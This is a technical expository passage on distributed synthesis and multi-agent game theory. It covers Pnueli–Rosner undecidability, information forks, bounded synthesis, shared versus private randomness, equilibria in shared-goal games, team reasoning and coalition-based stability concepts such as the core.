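Distributed synthesis replaces the reward with a temporal requirement that must hold whatever the environment does. Alonzo Church posed the problem for a single program in 1957. As Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game between the program and its environment. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, extended the problem to several processors with given connections between them. A solution gives each processor a finite-state program so that the programs together satisfy the requirement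 for every possible input.

Pnueli and Rosner found that this problem is undecidable for LTL requirements, even with only two processes. In their example, the environment sends signal a to process 1 and signal b to process 2. Neither process receives the other's signal, and they cannot communicate.

In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that an algorithm can solve the synthesis problem for every requirement if and only if the arrangement of processes has no information fork. An information fork exists when two processes receive information from the environment and neither can fully deduce what the other has received. Only processes whose programs the designer still has to find count towards a fork.

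The two-process example has a fork because process 1 doesn't know b and process 2 doesn't know a. If the environment also sends a to process 2, the fork disappears, because process 2 then knows everything process 1 knows and can work out what process 1 will do. In larger systems a fork is harder to spot. A ring of five processes that pass data in both directions has a fork, but a similar ring of four does not. Fixing the program of one suitable process in the ring of five also removes the fork. A simple algorithm can check for forks in time proportional to the number of variables times the square of the number of processes.

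Without a fork, we can rank the processes by how much they know. A synthesis algorithm can first let the best-informed process make every choice, then discard the solutions that require a less-informed process to act on information it lacks. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, report a 1979 result by Peterson and Reif that this takes n-fold exponential time for n ranked processes in the worst case, so each extra process adds another exponential. They also showed that synthesis is still possible when the ranking changes during a run. The ranking may even break down for a while, provided that it keeps returning and the requirement concerns only things that every process can observe.

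### Why two separate processes defeat every algorithm

Pnueli and Rosner's proof uses the same idea as the tiling puzzle, but applies it to a computation instead of a floor. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a configuration is a snapshot of its memory and internal state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts. The proof turns the question of whether a machine halts into a synthesis problem, as Jacobs and Bloem (2014) explain in *Parameterized Synthesis*.

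Each process receives start signals that the other can't see. After each signal, it must print a configuration of a given Turing machine. The first must be the machine's starting configuration. The environment may give one process a signal more than the other, but never two more. When both processes receive a signal at the same moment, the requirement compares what they print:

- If both have received the same number of signals, their configurations must be identical.
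- If one has received one more signal than the other, it must print the configuration that follows the other's.

A process can count the signals it has received, but it has no information about whether the other process has received the same number, one more or one fewer. To pass in all three cases, it must print the machine's true first configuration after the first signal, the true second configuration after the second, and so on.

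Each process must also eventually print a halting configuration. Suitable programs then exist if and only if the Turing machine halts, so an algorithm for distributed synthesis would solve the halting problem. If the processes could see each other's signals, they could meet the requirement even if the machine never halted, because after the first few signals both could print the same made-up halting configuration whenever they were level.

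This result rules out a single algorithm that works for every requirement, but many particular requirements remain easy. For example, the carts' alternating profile satisfies their requirement even if neither cart can observe anything. Undecidability also affects only the search for programs. If an engineer proposes a finite-state program for each process, a computer can combine the programs into one system and check it with ordinary LTL verification.

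### Searching for small programs

Bounded synthesis uses the fact that checking is easier than searching. The engineer sets a maximum number of internal states for each program and for the combined system. The computer then translates the question of whether suitable programs exist within these limits into a set of constraints and passes the constraints to a general-purpose solver. Any solution the solver finds describes the programs. If it finds none, the engineer raises the limits and tries again.

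In the corridor, a cart with one internal state must either always go or always wait, and none of the four combinations satisfies the system-wide requirement. If each cart has two states, the solver can find the alternating profile.

The method has no restriction on forks, but it isn't guaranteed to give an answer. Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann (2017), in *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics*, describe it as a semi-decision procedure. If suitable finite-state programs exist, the search eventually finds them, but otherwise it may run forever. It can conclude that none exist only when there is a proven upper limit on the size of the programs that need to be considered. A limit also makes the solver's work manageable in practice. When Finkbeiner and Schewe tried the approach in *SMT-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems*, the solvers of the time generally could not handle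 the constraints without a fixed bound.

Engineers often want every agent to run the same program, since identical parts are easier to build and maintain. However, Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2017) showed in *Symmetric Synthesis* that this requirement makes synthesis undecidable even for some arrangements without a fork. It also leaves no solution for the carts. If they run the same deterministic program from the same starting state and receive matching observations, they always make the same choice, so neither ever delivers.

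Identical programs can also help when the number of agents isn't known in advance. In a token ring, processes are arranged in a circle and pass around a single token, which they can use to take turns. For several common forms of requirement, a program that works in rings of up to five processes works in a ring of any size. Jacobs and Bloem used this fact to reduce the problem of designing a ring of unknown size to that of designing a small one. The smaller problem is still undecidable, so they applied bounded synthesis to it.

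### Letting agents exchange information

An engineer who finds an information fork may be able to remove it by adding a communication link. *Correct-by-Design Teamwork Plans for Multi-Agent Systems* (Abd Alrahman and Piterman, 2023) automates the choice of which messages to add. In its method, teamwork synthesis, the engineer describes what each agent can sense and do, how the environment may behave, and what the team should achieve. An algorithm then produces the agents' programs and any extra messages they need.

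It works in three steps:

1. Solve the problem as if one agent received every sensor reading and controlled every action.
2. Give each agent a copy of this solution. An agent carries out only its own actions, and sends a message whenever its sensors report something, so that all the copies stay in step.
3. Remove the messages that make no difference to the agent receiving them. Agents then listen to a channel only when they need to.

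The example is a production line with three robot arms. The tray arm detects when a human operator adds an item, while the processing and packaging arms have no sensors. In the solution, the tray arm alone responds to the first item. It then sends a message that only the processing arm receives, and the packaging arm joins in once processing is done. From then on, the processing and packaging arms also listen for messages about the next item, because the operator may now add one.

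The first step is ordinary single-agent synthesis, so the problem is decidable. For GR(1) requirements, this step takes time polynomial in the size of the environment model and the number of joint outputs, but the number of joint outputs can grow exponentially with the number of agents. The method avoids the undecidability of Pnueli and Rosner's problem because the engineer no longer fixes the connections between agents. It assumes that a message always reaches every agent listening for it.

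A recent result shows how much depends on that assumption. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two processes that send each other messages in rounds. Each message may contain everything its sender has seen, and at least one of the two messages arrives in every round. Synthesis is still undecidable, because a sender doesn't know whether its latest message arrived. In an earlier model, both processes immediately learned which messages had arrived, and synthesis was decidable whenever the number of consecutive rounds in which nothing arrived was bounded. The new model also meets that condition, since every round has at least one arrival.

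After r rounds there are 3ʳ possible histories of which messages arrived. We can line them up so that any two neighbours look the same to one of the processes, which must therefore act the same way in both. A requirement that compares the processes' outputs in each history then links their outputs along the whole line, and a long enough line can encode the steps of a computation.

Synthesis becomes decidable if the pattern of losses breaks the line into pieces of limited size. Bollig and colleagues proved that, for any loss pattern a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable exactly when the processes can repeatedly solve consensus, each time within a fixed number of rounds. Consensus means agreeing on one value that at least one of them proposed. For an engineer, a guaranteed time to reach agreement is therefore more useful than longer messages.

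### Shared and private randomness

All the plans so far have been deterministic. Randomising wouldn't help in a Dec-POMDP, because the team's expected reward would be an average of the expected rewards of deterministic profiles, and at least one of those profiles does as well as the average. Randomising can help against an opponent who knows the team's strategies and tries to defeat them. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, studied how much a team loses if its members can't share their random choices.

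In their example, two robots have to move an object past a sliding door. At each step, each robot pushes left or right while the environment opens one side of the door. If both robots push towards the open side, they succeed. If both push towards the closed side, the object stays where it is and they try again. If they push in different directions, the object breaks. The environment knows the robots' strategies but can't see the result of a coin toss before it moves the door.

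| Robots' source of randomness | Probability of success they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A private coin each | 1/3 |
| A shared coin, hidden from the environment | 1 |

Without randomness, the environment can predict every push and open the other side. With a shared coin, the robots always push the same way, so the object never breaks. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1/2, and the chance of success within n attempts is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is above 99.9% for ten attempts.

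For private coins, let p and q be the probabilities that the two robots push left. If the environment always opens the left side, each attempt succeeds with probability pq and leads to another attempt with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The overall chance of success is therefore

pq / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If it always opens the right side, the chance is

(1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

With fair coins, both formulas give (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. Any other choice of p and q makes at least one of them less than 1/3. For example, if both robots push left with probability 0.6, the environment can open the right side every time and limit their chance of success to 0.25. Remembering earlier attempts doesn't help, because Brice and colleagues proved that if a team can guarantee reaching its target with more than a given probability, it can do so with strategies that depend only on the current state.

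If the environment had to commit to its strategy first, the robots could both keep pushing towards a side that it opens with positive probability, and they would succeed with probability 1 without tossing coins. When the robots must commit first, the engineer can still help by loading the same secret list of random bits into both of them before they start. The list acts as a shared coin for as long as it lasts and stays secret.

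Private randomness also makes the planning problem harder. If team members share a hidden coin, deciding whether they can reach their target with probability 1 takes polynomial time, because the team acts as one player. With private coins, the problem is NP-complete, even for two team members and one opponent. Deciding whether the team can guarantee more than a given probability is NP-hard, even in a game with three states. This second problem is in ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a set of polynomial equations and inequalities, so it can be solved with polynomial memory. Its exact complexity remains open.

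The hardness proof again has two agents answer separately. The team claims to know k points in a network that are all linked to each other. Each member names one point and its number on the team's list, while the opponent picks two numbers to check. If the team's numbers don't match the opponent's, the round repeats. If they match, the team wins if its answers are consistent and loses otherwise. A team that has such a list can win with probability 1, while any other team wins with probability at most 3/4.

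Brice and colleagues also tested several algorithms, with a limit of 600 seconds per game. Translating a whole game into one formula failed even on small examples. Another method used a fast numerical optimiser to repeatedly improve a lower bound on the team's chance of winning. It solved the largest games and came close to the exact values where these were available. To check whether the team could win with probability 1, they used a solver that handled games with more than 97,000 transitions.

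Existing verification tools can fail to distinguish shared coins from private ones. PRISM-games, a widely used tool for games with chance, models a team as one player who can coordinate every random choice. For the two robots, it would give a success probability of 1. If an engineer gave each robot its own random number generator, that guarantee would be three times too high.

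## What a Nash equilibrium says when the agents share a goal

An engineer who writes both carts' programs doesn't need the concept of equilibrium, but we can still apply it to those programs. If every agent has the same goal, we can write u(σ) for how well the profile σ serves it. For the carts, u is 1 if the system-wide requirement holds and 0 if it fails. If the system has an environment, u is 1 only if the requirement holds whatever the environment does. A profile is an equilibrium of this shared-goal game if no agent can raise u alone, and team-optimal if no other available profile has a higher u.

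### Every team-optimal profile is an equilibrium

Take a team-optimal profile σ* and let some agent i switch to another strategy σ′ᵢ while the others keep theirs. The result is one more strategy profile, and no profile beats σ*, so

u(σ′ᵢ, σ*₋ᵢ) ≤ u(σ*).

This holds for every agent and every alternative strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* calls the observation obvious and credits it to a 1972 work by Marschak and Radner.

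The proof assumes that the designer could have chosen any profile that results from one agent changing its strategy. This assumption fails if the designer has to load the same program into every agent. Suppose two identical taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. With identical deterministic programs, the taxis can earn only 1, and either taxi could raise this to 2 by switching to the other trip. The best plan the designer can install is therefore not an equilibrium.

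If each taxi instead tosses a fair coin, the team earns 1.5 on average, and neither taxi can change that average alone. The same paper proves a general version for identical agents that may randomise: a symmetric profile is a Nash equilibrium if no small change, made identically by every agent, improves it. Suppose one agent could gain by switching to some action. If every agent shifts a tiny probability ε towards that action, the chance that exactly one agent acts differently is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is of order ε². For small enough ε, the gain from one agent switching outweighs any harm from several switching at once, so the original profile can't have been a local optimum.

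### An equilibrium can miss the shared goal

A game with two choices for each player shows that the converse is false. Each cell of the table gives the payoff that both players receive.

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses High | 2 | 0 |
| A chooses Low | 0 | 1 |

If both choose Low, a player who switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. So (Low, Low) is an equilibrium, although (High, High) is better for both. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the same payoffs to illustrate equilibria that neither player can improve alone.

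Even when agents share a goal, a Nash equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by any amount. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) describes two agents who face the same cost at every step. The cost is *a* if both choose their first action, −*a* if both choose their second, and *a* + 1 if their choices differ. When both choose their first action, either agent would raise the cost by 1 by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. It costs 2*a* more per step than the optimum, and *a* can be any positive number.

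When both carts have the full requirement, G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c, as their goal, the one-sided profile, in which A always goes and B always waits, is an equilibrium. The requirement fails because B never delivers, but neither cart can fix this alone. If B went, it would crash into A, and if A changed its behavior, B would still wait. The carts could meet the requirement by switching together to the alternating profile.

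Sharing the goal creates a bad equilibrium in which both carts always wait. This was not an equilibrium when each cart wanted only its own deliveries, but it is now, because neither cart can make the other deliver.

Subgame perfection doesn't exclude the one-sided profile either. The argument above works after any history without a crash, and after a crash the goal is lost whatever the carts do. To reject the profile, we need a test that covers joint changes, such as strong equilibrium, in which no group of agents can gain by changing strategy together.

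### What rational verification would report

We can derive what this means for rational verification from the definitions alone. Suppose every agent has the same LTL goal φ, the system has no environment, and φ is also the property to check.

E-Nash then stops being a game-theoretic question, because some equilibrium satisfies φ if and only if some run of the system does. An equilibrium that satisfies φ produces such a run. Conversely, if any run satisfies φ, some ultimately periodic run does too. Each agent can produce its part of that run with a finite-state strategy that steps through a fixed list of actions. These strategies achieve every agent's goal, so no agent can do better and the strategies form an equilibrium.

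We can therefore ignore equilibria and use an ordinary verification tool to check whether ¬φ holds on every run. If it doesn't, the tool's counterexample is a run that satisfies φ, and the engineer can read each agent's actions from it. This check is PSPACE-complete, whereas E-Nash is 2EXPTIME-complete when the agents have separate LTL goals. If there is also an environment, we need to determine whether some profile guarantees φ whatever the environment does. This is the synthesis problem, and the equilibrium condition again makes no difference.

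A-Nash can return "no" for a system that would work as its designer intends. It returns "no" for the corridor because the one-sided profile is an equilibrium that fails the shared goal φ, but the engineer would install the alternating profile, so the one-sided profile would never run. In a shared-goal game, A-Nash returns "yes" only if, for every profile that fails φ, some single agent could achieve φ by changing its own strategy. A "yes" can't result from a lack of equilibria, because a shared-goal game always has one. If φ is achievable, any profile that achieves it is an equilibrium, and if φ is impossible, no change helps any agent, so every profile is an equilibrium and A-Nash returns "no".

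The punishments that sustain some of these failing equilibria are also hard to believe. When agents share a goal, they can punish one that deviates only by making their own goal fail. In the standstill described earlier, where each cart punishes the other for going first, B would respond to a delivery by A by violating the requirement B is supposed to pursue. The case for checking only equilibria was that agents don't give up their goals for no gain, but this equilibrium depends on B being willing to do so.

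In the corridor, either cart can make the requirement fail from any state by waiting forever. Every ultimately periodic run therefore comes from some equilibrium, so A-Nash gives the same answer as ordinary verification, as it did when the carts were rivals. The same is true of any system in which at least two agents could each make the goal fail at any time by no longer contributing.

### Person-by-person optimality in control theory

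Control theorists describe the same gap as the difference between person-by-person optimality and team optimality. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, use "Nash equilibrium" and "person-by-person optimal" interchangeably when discussing teams. Charalambous, Charalambous and Hadjicostis (2013), in *Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems*, define both kinds of optimality. They justify settling for person-by-person optimality, the weaker condition, on the grounds that the decision makers don't communicate their actions to each other and so can't do better. That reasoning may fit members who each choose alone, but not a designer who chooses all the strategies in advance, because two players who have both been programmed to choose High don't need to communicate.

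For some teams, though, the weaker condition is enough. Radner proved the first result of this kind for static teams, in which no member's actions affect what another member observes. The actions are real numbers, or lists of them, and the team wants to minimise an expected cost. The theorem mainly requires the cost to be convex and continuously differentiable in the joint action. Convex means the cost of the midpoint between two joint actions is never more than the average of their costs. Under these conditions, and some technical ones that keep the relevant expectations finite, a profile is team-optimal if it is stationary. A profile is stationary if, for each member, the expected cost given what that member has observed has zero slope in that member's own action.

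Yüksel and Saldi state the theorem in a more general form due to Krainak and colleagues, and add that the optimum is unique if the cost is strictly convex. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), the generalisation mattered in practice because Radner's version made a finiteness assumption that ruled out some applications.

A small example shows how the conditions work. Two robots lift the ends of a plank to heights x and y. They want an average height of 1 and no tilt, so their cost is

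3(x − y)² + (x + y − 2)².

With the plank on the floor, the cost is 4. If one robot lifts its end to 0.5, the cost falls to 3 despite the tilt. The only point where neither robot can lower the cost by moving alone is x = y = 1, which is the optimum.

Replacing the squares with absolute values gives the cost 3|x − y| + |x + y − 2|, which is still convex but has a kink wherever the plank is level. When the plank is on the floor, the cost is 2, and if one robot alone raises its end by a height t, up to 2, the cost rises to 2 + 2t. Neither robot can lower the cost alone, although lifting together would bring it down to 0. Convexity without smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee that a Nash equilibrium minimizes the shared cost.

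The High-Low game fails the convexity condition even if the players may randomise. Let p and q be their probabilities of choosing High, so the expected payoff is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Because the team wants to maximise this payoff, the condition requires the payoff at the midpoint between two joint choices to be at least the average of their payoffs. Midway between (Low, Low) and (High, High), where p = q = 1/2, the payoff is 0.75, which is less than 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

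Convexity is harder to establish once one member's actions affect what another observes. One manageable case is a partially nested team, in which a member whose observations depend on a colleague's action also knows everything the colleague knew. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* (2019) uses the fact that person-by-person optimality implies team optimality in such teams if the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. This holds because these teams can be transformed into static ones. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) proves a similar implication for continuous-time systems, again under convexity conditions.

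### Equilibrium as a test and a method of search

Equilibrium is at least a necessary condition for a plan to be team-optimal. If one agent could improve the plan by changing only its own part, the plan isn't optimal, and making that change produces a better one. Testing for equilibrium is less useful when the shared goal is a requirement that a plan either meets or fails. A plan that meets the requirement is automatically an equilibrium, and for a plan that fails, the test finds only the repairs that a single agent can make.

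Looking at one agent at a time can also shrink the search for the true optimum. Mahajan and Mannan demonstrate this with their two devices that share a channel. If packets arrive independently at the two devices and one device's strategy is held fixed, the other's best reply needs only its own current queue and the information that both devices have, not its private record of earlier queues. This is true for every strategy the partner might use, including the one in the team-optimal profile, so the designer can leave out the old records without losing the optimum. Mahajan and Mannan warn, however, that a person-by-person optimal profile found by such a search can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

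The theorem about identical agents also applies to machine learning, where engineers often train one set of parameters that all the agents share. If training reaches a symmetric local optimum, retraining a single agent can't improve the result, so at least two agents have to change. Even a small joint change may be enough. In the taxi game with fair coins, once one taxi becomes slightly more likely to drive home, the other does better by always driving to work.

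To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for the best symmetric profiles in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When payoffs were random, the best profile they found was unstable in this way in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. In games whose highest payoffs required every player to choose the same action, the best profiles were stable.

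Agents that learn separately can escape a bad equilibrium by experimenting more when results are poor. In an idealised procedure that Yongacoglu and colleagues analyse, each agent knows whether the current profile is team-optimal. It tries a random strategy with a small probability γ if the profile is optimal, and with a much larger probability κ if it isn't. For a repeated High-Low game with γ = 0.001 and κ = 0.5, their bound implies that the agents are at (High, High) at least 96.9% of the time in the long run.

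Real agents don't know whether a profile is optimal. In the practical algorithm, each agent keeps its strategy nearly fixed for a long phase, estimates its cost, and compares that with its lowest estimate from recent phases. If the new estimate is clearly higher, the agent experiments more. The agents don't need to see each other's actions, but they must all see the state of the system and run the algorithm. An earlier algorithm by the same group guaranteed only an equilibrium.

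### Why rational players would choose High

When no designer fixes the strategies, the High-Low game is a puzzle for game theory. In experiments, nearly everybody chooses High. But Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that this choice doesn't follow from the players' rationality, even if each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on. High is the better choice for a player who expects the other to choose High, but the other player's choice depends on expectations in the same way. The same argument applies equally to Low.

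A player can't justify choosing High by treating the other player's choice as a coin toss, even though High would then be worth 1 on average and Low only 0.5. Gold and Colman (2018) explain why in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. If the argument were valid, the other player would follow it too and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption of a coin toss. Making the players more altruistic doesn't justify High either, because their payoffs are always equal, so any weighted average of the two leaves the payoff table unchanged.

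Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and others proposed changing the question. A player in ordinary game theory asks "What should I do?", while a player who uses team reasoning asks "What should we do?" and then carries out one part of the answer. Gold and Sugden write this as an argument for a member of a group, with three premises that must be common knowledge in the group:

1. Every member identifies with the group, which means treating it as a single agent with one objective.
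2. Every member wants to maximise the same function U.
3. One particular profile maximises U, and no other profile does equally well.

The conclusion is that the member should play its part in that profile. In High-Low, both players choose High. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) defines a "team reasoning equilibrium" as a profile that maximises the team's utility, so the term means the same as "team-optimal profile".

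The third premise limits where the argument applies. The two alternating schedules for the carts are equally good, so the argument doesn't determine which one to follow, and Gold and Sugden leave such cases open. The carts would need a tie-breaker, such as a rule that the cart with the lower serial number takes the odd steps.

Theorists also disagree about the first premise. Bacharach saw identifying with a group as a psychological process that some situations trigger more reliably than others. Sugden saw it as a choice, but not one that rationality requires. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show group identification to be rational in the usual sense of choosing good means to given ends, because that kind of rationality applies only after we have settled whose ends they are. They consider moral arguments more promising. A designer of machines can settle the matter by programming each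 agent to work out the best joint plan and do its part.

Sugden's more recent theory allows any convention that gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone, so it no longer singles out High. In High-Low, a player can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 by choosing High with probability 1/3. (Low, Low) gives each player 1, so the theory allows it too.

### Selecting the best equilibrium

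A game theorist might keep the ordinary question and add a rule for choosing among equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the payoff-dominance principle, under which rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everybody than all the others. This gives the right answer in High-Low. But every team-optimal profile is an equilibrium, so the best equilibria in a shared-goal game are exactly the best profiles overall, and we could have found them by maximising u directly.

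The principle also fails to explain why players choose High, because it assumes that they do. Gold and Colman report that Harsanyi and Selten themselves saw it as a temporary solution, and that Harsanyi later gave it up because of an argument by Robert Aumann about the Stag Hunt. In that game, two hunters get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and leaves the other with 0. A hunter who intends to defect still prefers the other to cooperate, since that yields 8 instead of 7, and so has a reason to promise cooperation too. The promise is therefore no evidence of what the hunter will do.

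Aumann's objection doesn't apply to High-Low, because a player who intends to choose Low wants the other to choose Low as well and has no reason to announce High. If the players can exchange one message before they choose, the receiver can believe it.

### Teammates built separately

Equilibrium analysis is more useful when agents share a goal but different people build them. Suppose two firms each supply a cart and program it to pursue the full requirement. Neither firm can install a joint plan, so a "no" answer to A-Nash is a useful warning that the carts could settle into a pattern that fails the requirement and that neither firm could fix by changing only its own software.

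A "yes" would give less assurance, because nothing ensures that agents are in equilibrium when they first meet. Carts that plan separately may both take the odd steps, as we saw at the start. Equilibrium analysis excludes that profile because either firm could have avoided the crash by choosing the even steps. But the first crash still violates the requirement permanently.

Trial runs would help, but if both firms respond to the crash by switching to the even steps, the carts crash again in the next trial. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe the same cycle and avoid it by having each agent switch only with some probability. If each firm switches with probability 1/2 after a failed trial, there is a 50% chance that exactly one switches, which prevents another crash.

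Bacharach also considered teammates who may not reason as a team. Let ω be the probability that a given player is a team reasoner, independently of the other, and suppose that all other players choose Low. If the team reasoners choose High, the expected payoff is

2ω² + (1 − ω)²,

while if they choose Low, it is 1. High is better only if ω is above 2/3. An agent whose partner may well be running older software could therefore serve the shared goal better by choosing Low. Sugden set a stricter condition, under which players should reason as a team only if they have reason to believe that the others will too.

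Loftin and colleagues ask what an agent would need to know to cooperate with strangers. They consider populations in which each member learns to do nearly as well as its best reply to its partner's observed behaviour, and any two members together do nearly as well as some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them. Even in such a population, the members could begin every encounter with a "secret code", an arbitrary sequence of actions, and refuse to cooperate with a partner who gets it wrong, so an outsider could fail even if it were perfectly rational and well disposed.

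*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) proves that the two conditions don't guarantee cooperation at a first meeting, and studies how much an outsider could learn by watching members interact. The number of observations needed to copy a member's whole strategy grows exponentially with the length of the game. The paper's alternative, which needs far fewer observations, is to imitate a member only until the pair has reached a good pattern of play, and then commit to that pattern. The partner, being a capable learner, will either keep to it or move to something better for itself.

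All of this assumes that the agents have the same goal, which a shared list of objectives doesn't ensure. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two commuters who both want a cheap and fast journey. Sharing a taxi costs each commuter 10 and takes 10 minutes, while the train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. A commuter who values a minute at more than 0.25 prefers the shared taxi, and one who values it at less prefers that both take the train. Two firms that both want fast deliveries and few crashes can disagree in the same way about how long a cart should wait.

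## Stability against groups: agreements, coalitions and faults

Nash equilibrium only considers changes by one agent at a time, so the one-sided profile is an equilibrium even when the carts share a goal. The same limitation applies when players are selfish. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each receives 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two receive 2 and the rest receive nothing. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, yet any two players could double their payoffs by switching together.

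### Two tests for groups

The oldest test of stability against groups is the strong Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959. A strategy profile is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of agents can change their strategies together so that every member does better, assuming all agents outside the group keep theirs.

The last condition is questionable when agents can make agreements, because the others may well respond to a deal that affects them. The core allows for this. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez and colleagues define it for agents with LTL goals. A coalition C has a beneficial deviation from a profile if

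1. the goal of every member of C fails under the profile, and
2. C has a joint strategy that makes all its members' goals hold, whatever the other agents do.

The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation. A joint strategy that succeeds whatever the others do also succeeds if they change nothing, so every strong Nash equilibrium is in the core.

The core can also contain profiles that aren't Nash equilibria. Suppose the carts have separate goals, A goes only at odd steps, and B always waits. B could deliver by going at even steps, so this is not an equilibrium. But it is in the core, because A could respond by going at every step, and then no strategy would let B deliver.

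Unlike the set of Nash equilibria, the core is never empty when agents have LTL goals. If a coalition makes a beneficial deviation from any profile, its members secure their goals whatever anyone else does, so later deviations by other coalitions can't hurt them. Each such deviation adds at least one agent to those who have secured their goals, so the deviations must eventually stop, at a profile in the core.

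### The carts under a shared goal

If both carts want the full requirement, G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c, the core contains only profiles that satisfy it, as an engineer would want. Under any profile that fails the requirement, both carts lose, and they can switch together to the alternating profile, which satisfies it.

Gutierrez and colleagues make the same point with two players who each control one variable and both want the two variables to be true forever. If both keep their variables false, neither can achieve the goal by changing alone, but the two can together. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) gives a networking example. A sender and a receiver want to transfer a file in n consecutive blocks over a line that sometimes loses a block, and they must start again after each loss. Neither can start the transfer alone, so staying idle is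 a Nash equilibrium in which the file never arrives. If both keep communicating, it arrives with probability 1.

The argument works for any shared goal φ that the agents can achieve. When φ fails, it fails for everyone, so the coalition of all agents can deviate to a profile that achieves it. The core and the set of strong Nash equilibria therefore both consist of exactly the team-optimal profiles.

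This removes the mismatch, but only by letting the whole team choose a plan together, which a designer already does. Checking whether φ holds throughout the core then reduces to ordinary verification, as E-Nash did for a shared goal.

If there is also an environment, it is useful to ask what all the agents together can guarantee against it. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives the example of two warehouse robots that must go to the same loading bay to lift a pallet, while other traffic may block the aisle. They have to serve two bays repeatedly. Each delivery earns 4 points for the production line its bay supplies, and each recovery from a blockage or a mix-up takes 1 point from each line. If traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, robots that alternate between the bays earn each line 4 − 2 = 2 points every six steps, an average of 1/3 per step.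 No joint strategy can guarantee both lines a higher average. This calculation covers only what the pair can achieve, not either robot's own goals.

### The carts under separate goals

Suppose the carts again belong to rival firms, with goals G F a and G F b, and the firms can sign enforceable contracts. The both-go profile is not in the core, because both carts lose and could agree to alternate. In every profile in the core, at least one cart delivers infinitely often, which is not true of every Nash equilibrium.

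But the one-sided profile is still stable. Cart A already achieves its goal, so it can't belong to a deviating coalition, and cart B can't guarantee its own goal alone because A might always go. The profile is also a strong Nash equilibrium, for similar reasons. A contract to alternate would let both carts achieve their goals, but A would gain nothing by signing it.

Gutierrez and colleagues give a simpler version of this situation. Player 1 chooses whether the system goes up or down and is content either way. Player 2 wants it to go up, player 3 wants it to go down, and neither has a choice. Players 1 and 3 could together secure both their goals, but "up" is still in the core because player 1 has no reason to join player 3.

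The core also contains the earlier pattern with a crash at every third step, because that pattern satisfies both firms' goals and neither firm has a reason to negotiate.

Suppose instead that each firm wants to maximize its average deliveries per step. The repeated crash gives each cart an average of 1/3, so both firms would agree to alternate for 1/2 each. The core now consists of the profiles in which the two averages add up to 1. It still includes the one-sided profile, where A would oppose alternating because its average would fall from 1 to 1/2. It also includes profiles with occasional crashes, if these are too rare to affect the long-run averages.

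Enforceable agreements let self-interested agents make changes that benefit every party to the agreement. They are not equivalent to a shared goal, which makes any improvement for the system an improvement for every agent.

### Checking the core

Like their Nash counterparts, the problems E-Core and A-Core ask whether an LTL property φ holds in some or in all profiles of the core. Gutierrez and colleagues solve them with alternating-time temporal logic (ATL*), which adds to LTL an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, meaning that coalition C has a joint strategy that makes ψ hold whatever the others do. For E-Core, the algorithm considers each possible set W of winners and checks two things:

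- Some run satisfies φ and the goals of the agents in W, but no other agent's goal.
- No coalition L of agents outside W can secure all its goals, so ⟨⟨L⟩⟩ fails for the conjunction of those goals.

For the carts with separate goals, the set W = {A} passes the second check because ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ G F b is false. The empty set doesn't pass, because the two carts together can secure both goals.

This procedure checks only runs, not the strategies behind them. A coalition's deviation has to succeed against every reply, so the particular replies in the original strategies don't matter. The procedure therefore gives the same answer for any two models that behave the same way step for step. Nash equilibria don't have this property when strategies depend only on past states.

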